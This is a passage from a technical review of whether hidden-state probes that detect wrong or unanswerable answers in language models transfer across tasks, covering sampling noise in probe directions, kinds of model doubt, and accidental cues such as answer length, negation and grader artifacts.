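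In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different samples of 500 examples from the same source. They reported that the probes had low cosine similarities with one another.

For mean differences, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the expected cosine between two halves:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / d.

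Here n is the number of examples with each label before the split, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and ρ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of a single entry. Suppose d is 4,096, ρ is 1, and the entries vary independently. The true direction then has an AUROC of 0.76. With 4,096 right answers and 4,096 wrong ones, κ is 1 and the expected cosine is 0.2, so two estimates of the same direction could look nearly perpendicular even with this much data.

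Some signals are much easier to estimate. Varshney compared harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with only 256 prompts of each kind, and found cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 between directions estimated from separate halves of the data. The averages for the two kinds of prompt were 33 to 61 standard deviations apart. A reference value therefore has to come from the signal under study, at the same sample size.

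The effect of noise can be estimated roughly from figures in the original paper by Armstrong and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measured mean difference was 11.2 times as long as the typical standard deviation of one entry, so its squared length was about 125 in these units. Noise alone would give an average of 50 differences, each with 4,096 entries, a squared length of about 4,096/50, or 82. That leaves 43 for the signal, so two independent estimates of the same direction, from 50 questions each, would have an expected cosine of about 43/125, or 0.35. The cosines of at most 0.10 between benchmarks in this model look less striking when compared with 0.35 than with 1. Noise of this size would also be consistent with the revised paper's finding that directions from different knowledge benchmarks agree.

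A probe can classify well even when its direction is poorly estimated. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that a probe with 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples may be able to separate the two groups in many ways. High accuracy within a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's cosine similarities with other probes are meaningful.

Sampling error is less likely to explain the results of Azizian and colleagues. Their TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes have a cosine similarity above 0.7, which would be very unlikely if either probe were mostly noise. Noise in the maths probes could still explain their low cosine similarity to these two probes.

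*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) averages over 100 random splits and keeps all the examples on a topic in the same half, so that shared topics can't raise the cosine. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a ceiling for comparing two datasets, A and B. If the cosine between halves is r_A for A and r_B for B, the cosine between the datasets can be expected to be at most √(r_A r_B), even if both measure the same thing. With values of 0.8 and 0.45, the ceiling is 0.6, so a cosine of 0.3 between the datasets is half the expected maximum. When the ceiling is very low, the comparison is too noisy to be useful.

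### Observations that would decide the question

Three possibilities remain. Tasks could share one direction, they could share a small subspace in which each task has its own direction, or their directions could be separate. The table compares what we would expect to see on a new task in each case. It uses mean differences, because fitted weights also depend on the noise:

| Test on a new task | One shared direction | Small shared subspace | Separate directions |
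| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between its mean difference and those of other tasks | Close to the split-half ceiling | Varies between pairs of tasks | About the same as for random directions |
| Best combination of other tasks' mean differences, compared with its own | As good, even with one other task | As good once there are enough other tasks | Much worse with any number of tasks |
| New probe trained after removing other tasks' mean differences | Near chance after removing one | Near chance after removing a few | Almost unaffected |

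The removal test is the most useful of these because changes in covariance can't distort its results. If tasks share a mean difference, removing it also gives right and wrong answers the same average on the new task, so no linear probe can tell them apart.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* ran similar tests for the truth of statements. After it removed the directions that worked in every domain, new probes still did well on their own domain but fell towards chance on others. When it instead removed information about truth in selected domains, some new probes still transferred to some of the remaining domains. The model therefore has general, narrow and intermediate directions for truth. The narrow directions also had more influence on its answers. Steering along them raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made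 performance slightly worse.

The evidence that datasets share a small subspace for answer correctness is incomplete. Cho and colleagues found that 2 to 8 dimensions were enough to detect correct supplied answers on TruthfulQA in each of 11 models. In five of the models, they also swapped parts of the hidden state between right and wrong answers, which affected predicted correctness most when they swapped one to five dimensions. These results suggest that the signal within a dataset occupies few dimensions, but each dataset could have its own small subspace.

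Bhandari and colleagues tested how many dimensions transfer requires. They kept only the directions along which Gemma-2-2b's hidden states varied most on TriviaQA, then trained a small neural-network probe on those. With 64 of the 2,304 dimensions, the probe kept 95% of its margin over chance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 dimensions, its PopQA result was no longer significant. Transfer to PopQA may depend on many dimensions, or it may depend on just one direction along which the hidden states vary little, which this method would discard early.

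## Do different kinds of doubt share a signal?

Lee and colleagues suggested that their datasets had different mean differences because each contained a different type of false answer. If so, a probe may fail on a new dataset because the model has something different to be unsure about. The main possibilities are:

- The model lacks a fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Brenda Johnston. A model that has learned nothing about her may answer that she was born in Portland.
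- The question is ambiguous. "Who won the World Cup?" has a different answer for each year and sport.
- The question has no answer the model could give. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, suggest asking whether a coin the user has just flipped landed on heads.
- The model makes a slip in a long calculation. It may set up a ten-step problem correctly, then write 7 × 8 = 54 in the sixth step and carry the error through to the end.

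Missing facts and slips lead models to answer clear, answerable questions wrongly, while ambiguity and unanswerability are properties of the question itself. A study that changes the kind of doubt therefore often also switches from labelling answers to labelling questions, or the reverse.

### Unanswerable questions

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, on questions about a passage that sometimes lacked the answer. The questions came from the datasets SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Those in MuSiQue require facts from several paragraphs.

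The models usually answered even when a question was unanswerable. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 scored 5.7 out of 100 for recognising unanswerable questions, but 85.6 when told in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions flagged.) A linear probe scored about 86 with either prompt, so the hidden states contained information about whether a question was answerable even when the model answered an unanswerable one.

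Probes did worse when they were trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another, but they still beat probes trained on the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context. That baseline is weak. About 69% of the Natural Questions test items were unanswerable, so labelling every item "unanswerable" would give an F1 score of about 82.

Kamiński and colleagues ran a stronger version of this test in October 2026. They tested six models of 8 to 31 billion parameters on three kinds of unanswerable question, with two datasets for each kind: maths problems with missing information (SUM and UMWP), questions about passages that lack the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and "known-unknowns" that nobody can settle (SelfAware and KUQ). Half the questions in each dataset are answerable. The probes read the last token of the prompt.

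| Test | AUROC across the six models |
| --- | --- |
| Within each dataset, averaged over datasets | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Between the two maths datasets | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Between the two passage datasets | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Between maths and SQuAD, layer chosen using four datasets | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Between maths and SQuAD, layer chosen using all six | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Between maths and MuSiQue, layer chosen using all six | 0.17 to 0.90 |
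| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |

The transfer between passage datasets confirms Slobodkin and colleagues' finding in newer models with better controls. Each MuSiQue question appears twice, once with the paragraphs it needs and once with a similar but unhelpful paragraph swapped in. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.48 on MuSiQue, so wording is unlikely to explain the probes' success.

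Before the first transfer run, the team decided to conclude that the signals were separate if the average AUROC between datasets was either at most 0.65 or at least 0.20 below the within-dataset average. The team recorded this rule in its own code repository 12 minutes before the first result, which shows that the rule came first but isn't an independent registration. Four of the six models met the rule, all through the 0.20 drop. Their probes still averaged 0.72 to 0.76 on other datasets, well above chance, and two of the four were close to the threshold.

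Whether a model met the rule also depended on how the team chose the layer. They first used the layer with the best average within-dataset score, which requires labels from every dataset. When they chose each probe's layer from its training dataset alone, all six models met the rule. The second method is closer to real use, where labels for the new task are unavailable, but it gives weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the best layer for one dataset may be a poor choice for another.

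### Questions that nobody can settle

The near-chance transfer from SelfAware to SUM is weaker evidence for a separate kind of doubt than it seems, because the probes, which scored about 0.995 within SelfAware, may have learned differences in wording. SelfAware's answerable questions come from ordinary trivia collections, while its unanswerable ones were written separately, and word frequencies alone distinguish the two with an AUROC of 0.94.

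Kamiński and colleagues leave unresolved whether different kinds of doubt share a signal. When they removed the part of the hidden state that word frequencies could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three models but stayed at 0.63 or below in the other three. Known-unknowns had a distinct mean-difference direction in all six models, but the separation was no longer significant in any of them after the team corrected for correlated noise.

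Transfer in the opposite direction has worked better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) computed mean-difference directions from questions about passages and applied them to SelfAware. F1 was between 46 and 57 with the original cut-off, and between 71 and 79 with a new one. These directions can't have been fitted to SelfAware's wording, so the result is evidence against known-unknowns having a completely separate signal. On CREPE, a set of questions with false assumptions (such as "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in chemistry?"), F1 was only 59 to 62, even with a new cut-off.

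Kamiński and colleagues had a similar problem with cut-offs when they tested probes on kinds of unanswerable question left out of training. In two models, the cut-off flagged 94% to 99% of maths problems as unanswerable and no SQuAD questions, though half of each set was unanswerable. The probes still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

### When the missing information arrives later

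A question can become answerable as the user adds details during a conversation. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations about school maths, short Python functions and sentences based on data records. In one, the user says in separate messages that she baked 6 trays of muffins, that each tray holds 12, that she sells them for $2 each, and that she gives away a quarter of the muffins before selling the rest. The model needs all four facts to work out that she will raise $108.

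The source of doubt here is missing information, as in SUM, but probes trained on single questions failed. In the middle and late layers, where these probes normally work best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. The probes transferred usefully only in the first couple of layers (AUROC 0.77 to 0.85), and the team attributes part of this to surface features of the text.

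Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but so did a rule based only on how far the conversation had progressed. Among conversations compared at the same turn, the probes averaged about 0.80 and a word-frequency classifier scored 0.79. The hidden states therefore gave little or no advantage over the text.

The team also used these probes to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. Between 74% and 88% of the turns the probes flagged lacked information, compared with 54% to 58% of turns flagged at random. But task success rose significantly in only two of the four models and fell in one. Asking whenever information was missing would have raised success by at most another 0.08, so better detection alone would not have helped much. The models often failed to use the user's replies well.

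### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

Ambiguity appears easy to detect. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained linear probes that separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy. They used two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the four entries of the hidden state with the largest probe weights were the same for both datasets.

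However, the probes may be detecting a question's length rather than its ambiguity. A clear question is often longer because it includes a date or place that an ambiguous one lacks. The team averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a question. If an entry in the hidden state is very large at one token and small at the rest, its average falls as the question gets longer, and a probe could use that average to estimate length.

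Hager and colleagues tested whether an ambiguity signal also predicts wrong answers. They trained probes on AmbigQA's ambiguity labels and tested them on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of hard exam questions. Across three models, two token positions and both question sets, the twelve AUROCs averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.44 to 0.68. They conclude that the ambiguity and correctness distinctions are "too dissimilar to generalize". But probes trained on the correctness of answers to easy questions averaged only 0.59 on the same tests, so the change in the kind of doubt may explain only a small part of the failure.

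*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer contrast using probes trained on SQuAD with Google's Gemma 2. At layer 31, the probes transferred well to equations with an undefined variable, such as finding n × t when the prompt gives values only for n and u. They did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities, where the model had to recognise whether it knew the person. SQuAD and the equations both require checking whether the prompt contains the necessary information, while the celebrity questions depend on the model's memory. This fits the idea that the source of doubt matters more than the subject. However, the probes transferred considerably less well to the equations at layer 20, and results also got worse when the team trained on a different set of questions about passages.

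### Different errors on the same task

Cheang and colleagues kept the task fixed and compared two causes of wrong answers. They had models complete factual statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and that city, or it may guess "Portland" for Brenda Johnston because it has learned nothing about her. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) makes a related distinction between missing knowledge and mistakes a model makes despite knowing the answer.

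The team separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, this gave 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 others.

Detection methods identified errors without a strong association with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, compared with only 0.48 to 0.69 for association-driven errors. This difference would not show in a single figure for factual recall. The mix of errors also depends on how popular the subject is, judged by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were errors without a strong association. For the most popular, 34% were errors without a strong association and 14% were association-driven errors. A probe could therefore perform much worse on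 famous people than on obscure ones, even though the task is the same.

This result follows partly from the sorting method, which selects errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. But the distinction also affected later training. When the team trained the model to refuse questions that had led to errors, it learned to refuse 82% of those without a strong association but only 33% of the association-driven ones. This fits Yax and colleagues' argument that confident mistakes can look much like knowledge inside the model.

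### Slips in long reasoning

A probe at the end of the prompt can only estimate the risk of a slip, because the model has not started calculating yet. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed their probes inside the reasoning instead. Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try again. The team divided the text into these attempts, labelled each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each attempt.

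They used three maths datasets of increasing difficulty (GSM8K, MATH and the competition problems of AIME) and a set of logic questions called KnowLogic. These are the AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

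The paper concludes that probes transfer between maths datasets, but not reliably between maths and logic. The maths probes scored poorly on logic, but even a probe trained on logic scored only 0.67 there, 0.04 more than the probe trained on MATH. The logic probe scored higher on all three maths datasets than on logic. In a larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the logic probe scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on maths.

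Probes did not always transfer between maths datasets. In QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.76 on logic but only 0.55 on GSM8K, another maths dataset. Calibration could be poor even when a probe still ranked answers well. The logic probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.17 to 0.31 on maths, compared with 0.07 on logic.

These results suggest that errors in long reasoning leave a signal that maths and logic partly share. The signal may depend on the model's training, since probes did much worse on MATH with the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The datasets also share a format, because every probe reads the end of a written attempt at an answer.

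### Task or reason for being wrong

If the reason for being wrong predicts transfer better than the task does, probes should work on new tasks where the reason stays the same and fail where it changes. The tests that change the task or format give mixed support:

| Trained on | Tested on | Is the source of doubt similar? | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in logic | Errors in maths, six reasoning models | Yes | 0.61 to 0.91 |
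| Maths problems with missing information | SQuAD passages without the answer, and the reverse | Partly | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Single questions with missing information | Conversations with missing information, middle and late layers | Yes | 0.20 to 0.55 in three of four models |
| Questions nobody can settle | Maths problems with missing information | No | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Ambiguous questions | Wrong answers to hard exam questions | No | 0.44 to 0.68 |
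| Wrong trivia answers | Wrong GSM8K answers, probed before the answer | No | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The successful transfer from logic to maths is hard to explain if every task has its own signal. A difference in task also can't explain why detection works for one kind of factual error and mostly fails for another. The reason a model is wrong therefore seems to be a better guide than the task to whether a signal will generalise. It isn't enough by itself, though, because probes for missing information failed when the information was spread over a conversation.

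Kamiński and colleagues' probes transferred most consistently between their two maths datasets and between their two passage datasets. The datasets in each pair share both a task and a reason why their questions are unanswerable, so these results don't help to choose between the two explanations. Researchers could also define the reasons too flexibly. After almost any failed transfer, they could split a reason into two narrower ones and claim that the probe had detected only one of them.

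Code would be a useful test because programs fail for several of these reasons. The instructions may be ambiguous, the model may not know a library function, or it may make a logical error. Cohen and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer to code, but they did not separate failures by cause. An agent working through many steps could run into all of these problems in a single task, but none of the tests in the table covers such an agent.

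## Do probes fail because they learn accidental cues?

A probe can also fail when the kind of doubt stays the same, because it can learn any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, including accidental ones. Supporters of a shared confidence signal often blame failed transfer on these accidental cues. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the problem to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so labels a cow on sand as a camel.

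The main cues are:

- **Answer length.** A model may give short answers when it knows a fact and long ones when it doesn't.
- **Phrasing.** Hedges, negations and unusual word order can go along with right or wrong answers.
- **Question topic.** If a model is good at geography and bad at sport, the subject alone predicts many errors.
- **Answer format.** Yes/no answers, full sentences and answers supplied by the experimenter can have very different error rates.
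- **The way labels are made.** A grader that wrongly rejects long answers creates a link between length and "correctness" that isn't real.

### A cue that helps on one dataset and hurts on another

Suppose a model gives three right and three wrong answers on each of two datasets. The hidden states contain a real confidence signal, equally strong in both. They also contain the length of the answer. In dataset A the right answers are short and the wrong ones long, and in dataset B it is the other way round. One probe uses only the signal, and another adds 4 points for a short answer:

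| | Signal only, A or B | Signal plus length, A | Signal plus length, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of right answers | 8, 6, 4 | 12, 10, 8 | 8, 6, 4 |
| Scores of wrong answers | 7, 3, 1 | 7, 3, 1 | 11, 7, 5 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Training on A favours the probe that uses length, which then does worse than chance on B. A researcher might conclude that B has a different uncertainty direction, even though the original signal would have scored 0.78 on B. On another dataset where the correct answers are short, the length probe would score 1.00 again and appear to transfer perfectly.

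### Length and the choice of grader

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found a length cue in common tests of uncertainty signals. They compared eight uncertainty measures, including trained probes, on four question sets and four models, most with about 7 billion parameters. They graded the same answers with each of seven automatic methods.

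One popular grader, ROUGE-L F1, measures how many words the answer and the reference share in the same order, relative to the length of both. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.29. Several papers use a cut-off of 0.5, which would mark this correct answer wrong. A confidence score based on the probability of the whole answer also falls with length, because each added token lowers that probability. The grade and the confidence score can then agree because both fall as answers get longer, whether or not the answers are true.

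Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty measures when the grader used word overlap or text embeddings, but came last when another language model graded the answers. They had four people judge each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with those judgments best.

Not every grading error causes this problem. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the paper's expression for the measured AUROC simplifies to

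measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. Every method's margin over chance shrinks by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the grader's errors and the score both depend on length, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, by a different amount for each method. A trained probe may also learn to predict the grader's mistakes, because its training labels contain them.

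A simple rule based on length can outperform a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared such a rule with two hidden-state probes, and the rule did better in all 20 runs of a pooled test.

### Topic and task type

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) showed how much a detector can gain by recognising the task. It used RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied material, in which human annotators marked content that the material did not support. For Llama-2 7B, the share of responses with unsupported content varied across the dataset's three tasks: 86% for turning structured data into text, 52% for answering questions and 46% for summarising.

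The team built a classifier that ignores the response and predicts an error for every item in the data task and for no other item. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's method and 0.73 to 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internals. The ReDeEP version that scored 0.73 across all tasks scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the data task when each was tested separately, so that recognising the task was no help. A linear probe on the last layer could identify the data task perfectly, so a probe trained on all three tasks could easily have used this cue.

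Logistic regression on the hidden states scored 0.80 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 within tasks. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about errors beyond the type of task. However, logistic regression trained on RAGTruth scored only 0.51 on SQuAD.

Transfer between RAGTruth's tasks was also poor, with AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.56 for logistic regression. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes trained and tested on a single task in the same experiment scored only 0.56 to 0.60, so they had little signal to transfer.

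Topic can also be a cue when all the questions are factual. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes with classifiers that use only the question, including its words, length and subject. On ConfabQA, the paper's own set of 784 factual questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. On PopQA, the gain was about 4 points for the same model but 25 for Llama 3.2 3B.

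The Llama probe also transferred much better. Across ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA, it kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common label, while transfer collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. The accidental-cue explanation predicts this pattern, since a probe that has learned little beyond the question's wording should do poorly on a new dataset. But with only three models, another difference between them could be the cause. A larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only about 6 points on PopQA, so size alone doesn't explain Llama's advantage.

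Comparing answers to the same question removes topic and difficulty as cues, but others can remain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, almost the same as the 0.681 from output probabilities combined with six features of the question. The study then compared 237 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The right answer stated its conclusion later in 78% of pairs, so a probe could have beaten chance using only when the conclusion appeared.

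### Negation, typos and translation

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B and then tested the probes on negated statements. One original statement is "The earth orbits the sun", which becomes "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were small neural networks, and the scores come from the best of ten for each layer and dataset:

| Test statements | Accuracy in three late layers |
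| --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Negated facts, with negated company statements in training | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Negated company statements, no negations in training | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Negated company statements, with negated facts in training | 0.57 to 0.63 |

Negating a statement reverses its label, so an accuracy of 37% means that the probe gave 63% of the negated facts the original statement's label, as if it had partly ignored the "not". Adding negations on another subject to the training data helped only a little, even though that data now also included the original version of every test statement.

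Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes learned a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being both true and free of negation. The probes could also have learned whether a statement is widely believed or sounds like Wikipedia. Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities with better training data, but they have to use statements they can confidently label as true or false, and such statements tend to share many of these properties.

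Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels, had a similar problem. It trains a probe so that its scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. In LLaMA 30B's last layer, the probe's average score was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect negation, and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was only 55%.

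These failures could mean that the probe missed a signal or that the model has no stable signal to find. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on altered statements. They used four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original true and false statements. Negation did not lower the AUROC of a retrained neural-network probe, so the information was still in the model. This supports Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the trained probe was at fault.

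By contrast, typos, added punctuation and unusual word order lowered AUROC even when the probes were retrained on similarly altered text, and the loss grew as the text became less predictable to the model. A cue specific to the original training data can't explain this, because each new probe was trained and tested on the same kind of text. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on familiar wording. AUROC fell most steeply for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and stayed almost flat for Gemma-3 4B.

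But heavy typos may make a statement hard to understand, which would weaken any signal about its truth. Translation into French and Spanish also lowered AUROC, although it did not make the text less predictable. Kyriakou and colleagues still trained useful probes in both languages, so the drop need not be severe.

### Supplied answers

The way a dataset presents its answers can also provide a cue. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 error detectors on six datasets using Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of them on eleven other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one. A simple comparison of the wording of the false and reference answers, without access to the model, achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

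This baseline uses the reference answer, so its high scores don't prove that the detectors relied on wording. A more direct test replaced HaluEval's supplied answers with ones the model generated. The AUROC of DRIFT, the paper's own linear probe on changes in the hidden state between layers, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Part of that drop may instead be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than false answers written by something else.

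The strongest probes still did well on HaluBench, which the paper classes as a set of freely generated answers. Azaria and Mitchell's method and DRIFT both scored 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. But HaluBench may also contain accidental cues, because the wording baseline scores 0.77 on it in the paper's results table, even though the paper describes that baseline as near chance on generated answers.

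Cues in the prompt can also make a probe fail. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier truthfulness probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character's prompt, so that recognising the prompt couldn't help.

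### Balancing the training labels

Bhandari and colleagues, whose probes judge whether an added "True" or "False" is accurate, designed this method to make accidental cues useless during training. Their three models answered each of 20,000 TriviaQA training questions 32 times, and the team kept the distinct answers. Adding each word to right and wrong answers gives four groups:

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
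| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | True | Accurate |
| Right | False | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | Accurate |

All four groups are equally common in the training data. Even if most short answers are right, half of them have the label "accurate" and half "inaccurate", so length alone can't predict the label. Nor can phrasing, topic or any other feature of the question and answer. The added word doesn't help by itself either.

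The main probe was a neural network with three small hidden layers. The team chose its layer using TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to HaluEval (without the supporting passages) and PopQA. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network in the usual way, to predict whether an answer was right from the hidden state at its end. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Training labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
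| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2b | Four balanced groups | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Four balanced groups | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Right or wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | Four balanced groups | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | Right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, as we would expect if they had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. Qwen's ordinary probe was much worse than the balanced one even on TriviaQA, so the balanced probe's advantage on HaluEval may have little to do with cues.

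The comparison changes both the labels and the token position, and the added word may just be a better place to probe. Training an ordinary probe at the same word would separate the two effects, as Bhandari and colleagues point out. The two kinds of probe were also sometimes tested on different numbers of answers. For Llama on PopQA, the balanced test set came from 710 answers and the ordinary one from 2,883. Llama's gains of 0.02 on HaluEval and 0.04 on PopQA are small enough for such differences to matter.

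Balancing doesn't remove every accidental cue either. Suppose half the answers are short, and 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones are right. A probe could predict "accurate" when "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and "inaccurate" otherwise. It would be correct 80% of the time without using any confidence signal. Neither length nor the added word is useful alone, but a neural network can combine them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network probes may do this.

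A linear probe can't combine two separate features in this way, although the language model may already have combined them in its hidden state. The linear results are therefore better evidence that probes detect something more than accidental cues. The LDA probes scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on HaluEval and between 0.56 and 0.66 on PopQA, always significantly above chance.

The neural networks beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, and beat every linear probe in five of the six tests on new datasets. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. Lee and colleagues had suggested that poor covariance estimates can cause such gaps. That is unlikely here, because the probes had at least 643,000 training examples and stabilising the covariance changed the LDA scores by at most 0.01. The loophole could still explain the gap, because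 only the neural networks could easily learn to use it.

For Gemma, transfer to PopQA also needed more dimensions than transfer to HaluEval. The network had to keep 256 dimensions to match the full probe on PopQA. With only 32, it still kept 82% of its margin over chance on TriviaQA, the training dataset, so a test on that dataset can miss the loss in transfer.

All three datasets consist of factual questions, and none of the models has more than about 3 billion parameters. The balanced probes also have modest AUROCs on new datasets, from 0.57 to 0.74.

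### Transfer that rests on shared cues

Accidental cues can also make transfer look better than it is. Probes transfer most reliably among general-knowledge datasets, which often have similar questions, short answers and the same grader. Some of that success could come from cues the datasets share.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer results for DRIFT suggest that probes can fail because they learn accidental cues. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench but only 0.64 on HaluEval itself in the same experiment. Three probes that were below chance on their own datasets scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, so they tended to rank its answers in the wrong order. A probe that has learned nothing useful about correctness should usually score near 0.5. Some obvious difference between HaluBench's right and wrong answers, such as length or source, may have moved the scores away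 from 0.5.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing detectors on a dataset not used for training or tuning, and comparing them with naive classifiers. A new dataset will reveal that a probe relies on an accidental cue only if the cue changes between datasets. A better control is to train a classifier on only the suspected cues in the original dataset, then check whether the probe outperforms it on the new one.

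Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a text classifier as a control for cues in the text, and it did worse than their trivia direction on several new datasets. They also probed the model before it had written anything, so the length and phrasing of the answer could not directly affect the hidden state. Shared cues in the text are therefore unlikely to explain all of the transfer between factual datasets.

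Balancing a probe's training data may also not help when the language model itself relies on an accidental association. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) measured how often the people, places or things in a question and answer occur together. Every detection method tested, including linear probes, performed worse when they occurred together more often. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors driven by associations are hard to detect.

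The evidence that removing cues improves transfer comes from factual questions, where different tasks already share some signal. Transfer from trivia to maths is harder, and the trivia direction fell close to chance on GSM8K. Bhandari and colleagues' method would also work there. Researchers could add "True" or "False" after each maths solution and test a balanced trivia probe on it. If a linear probe still failed, cues in the trivia answers would be a less likely explanation.

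## Can broader training or other features give a general signal?

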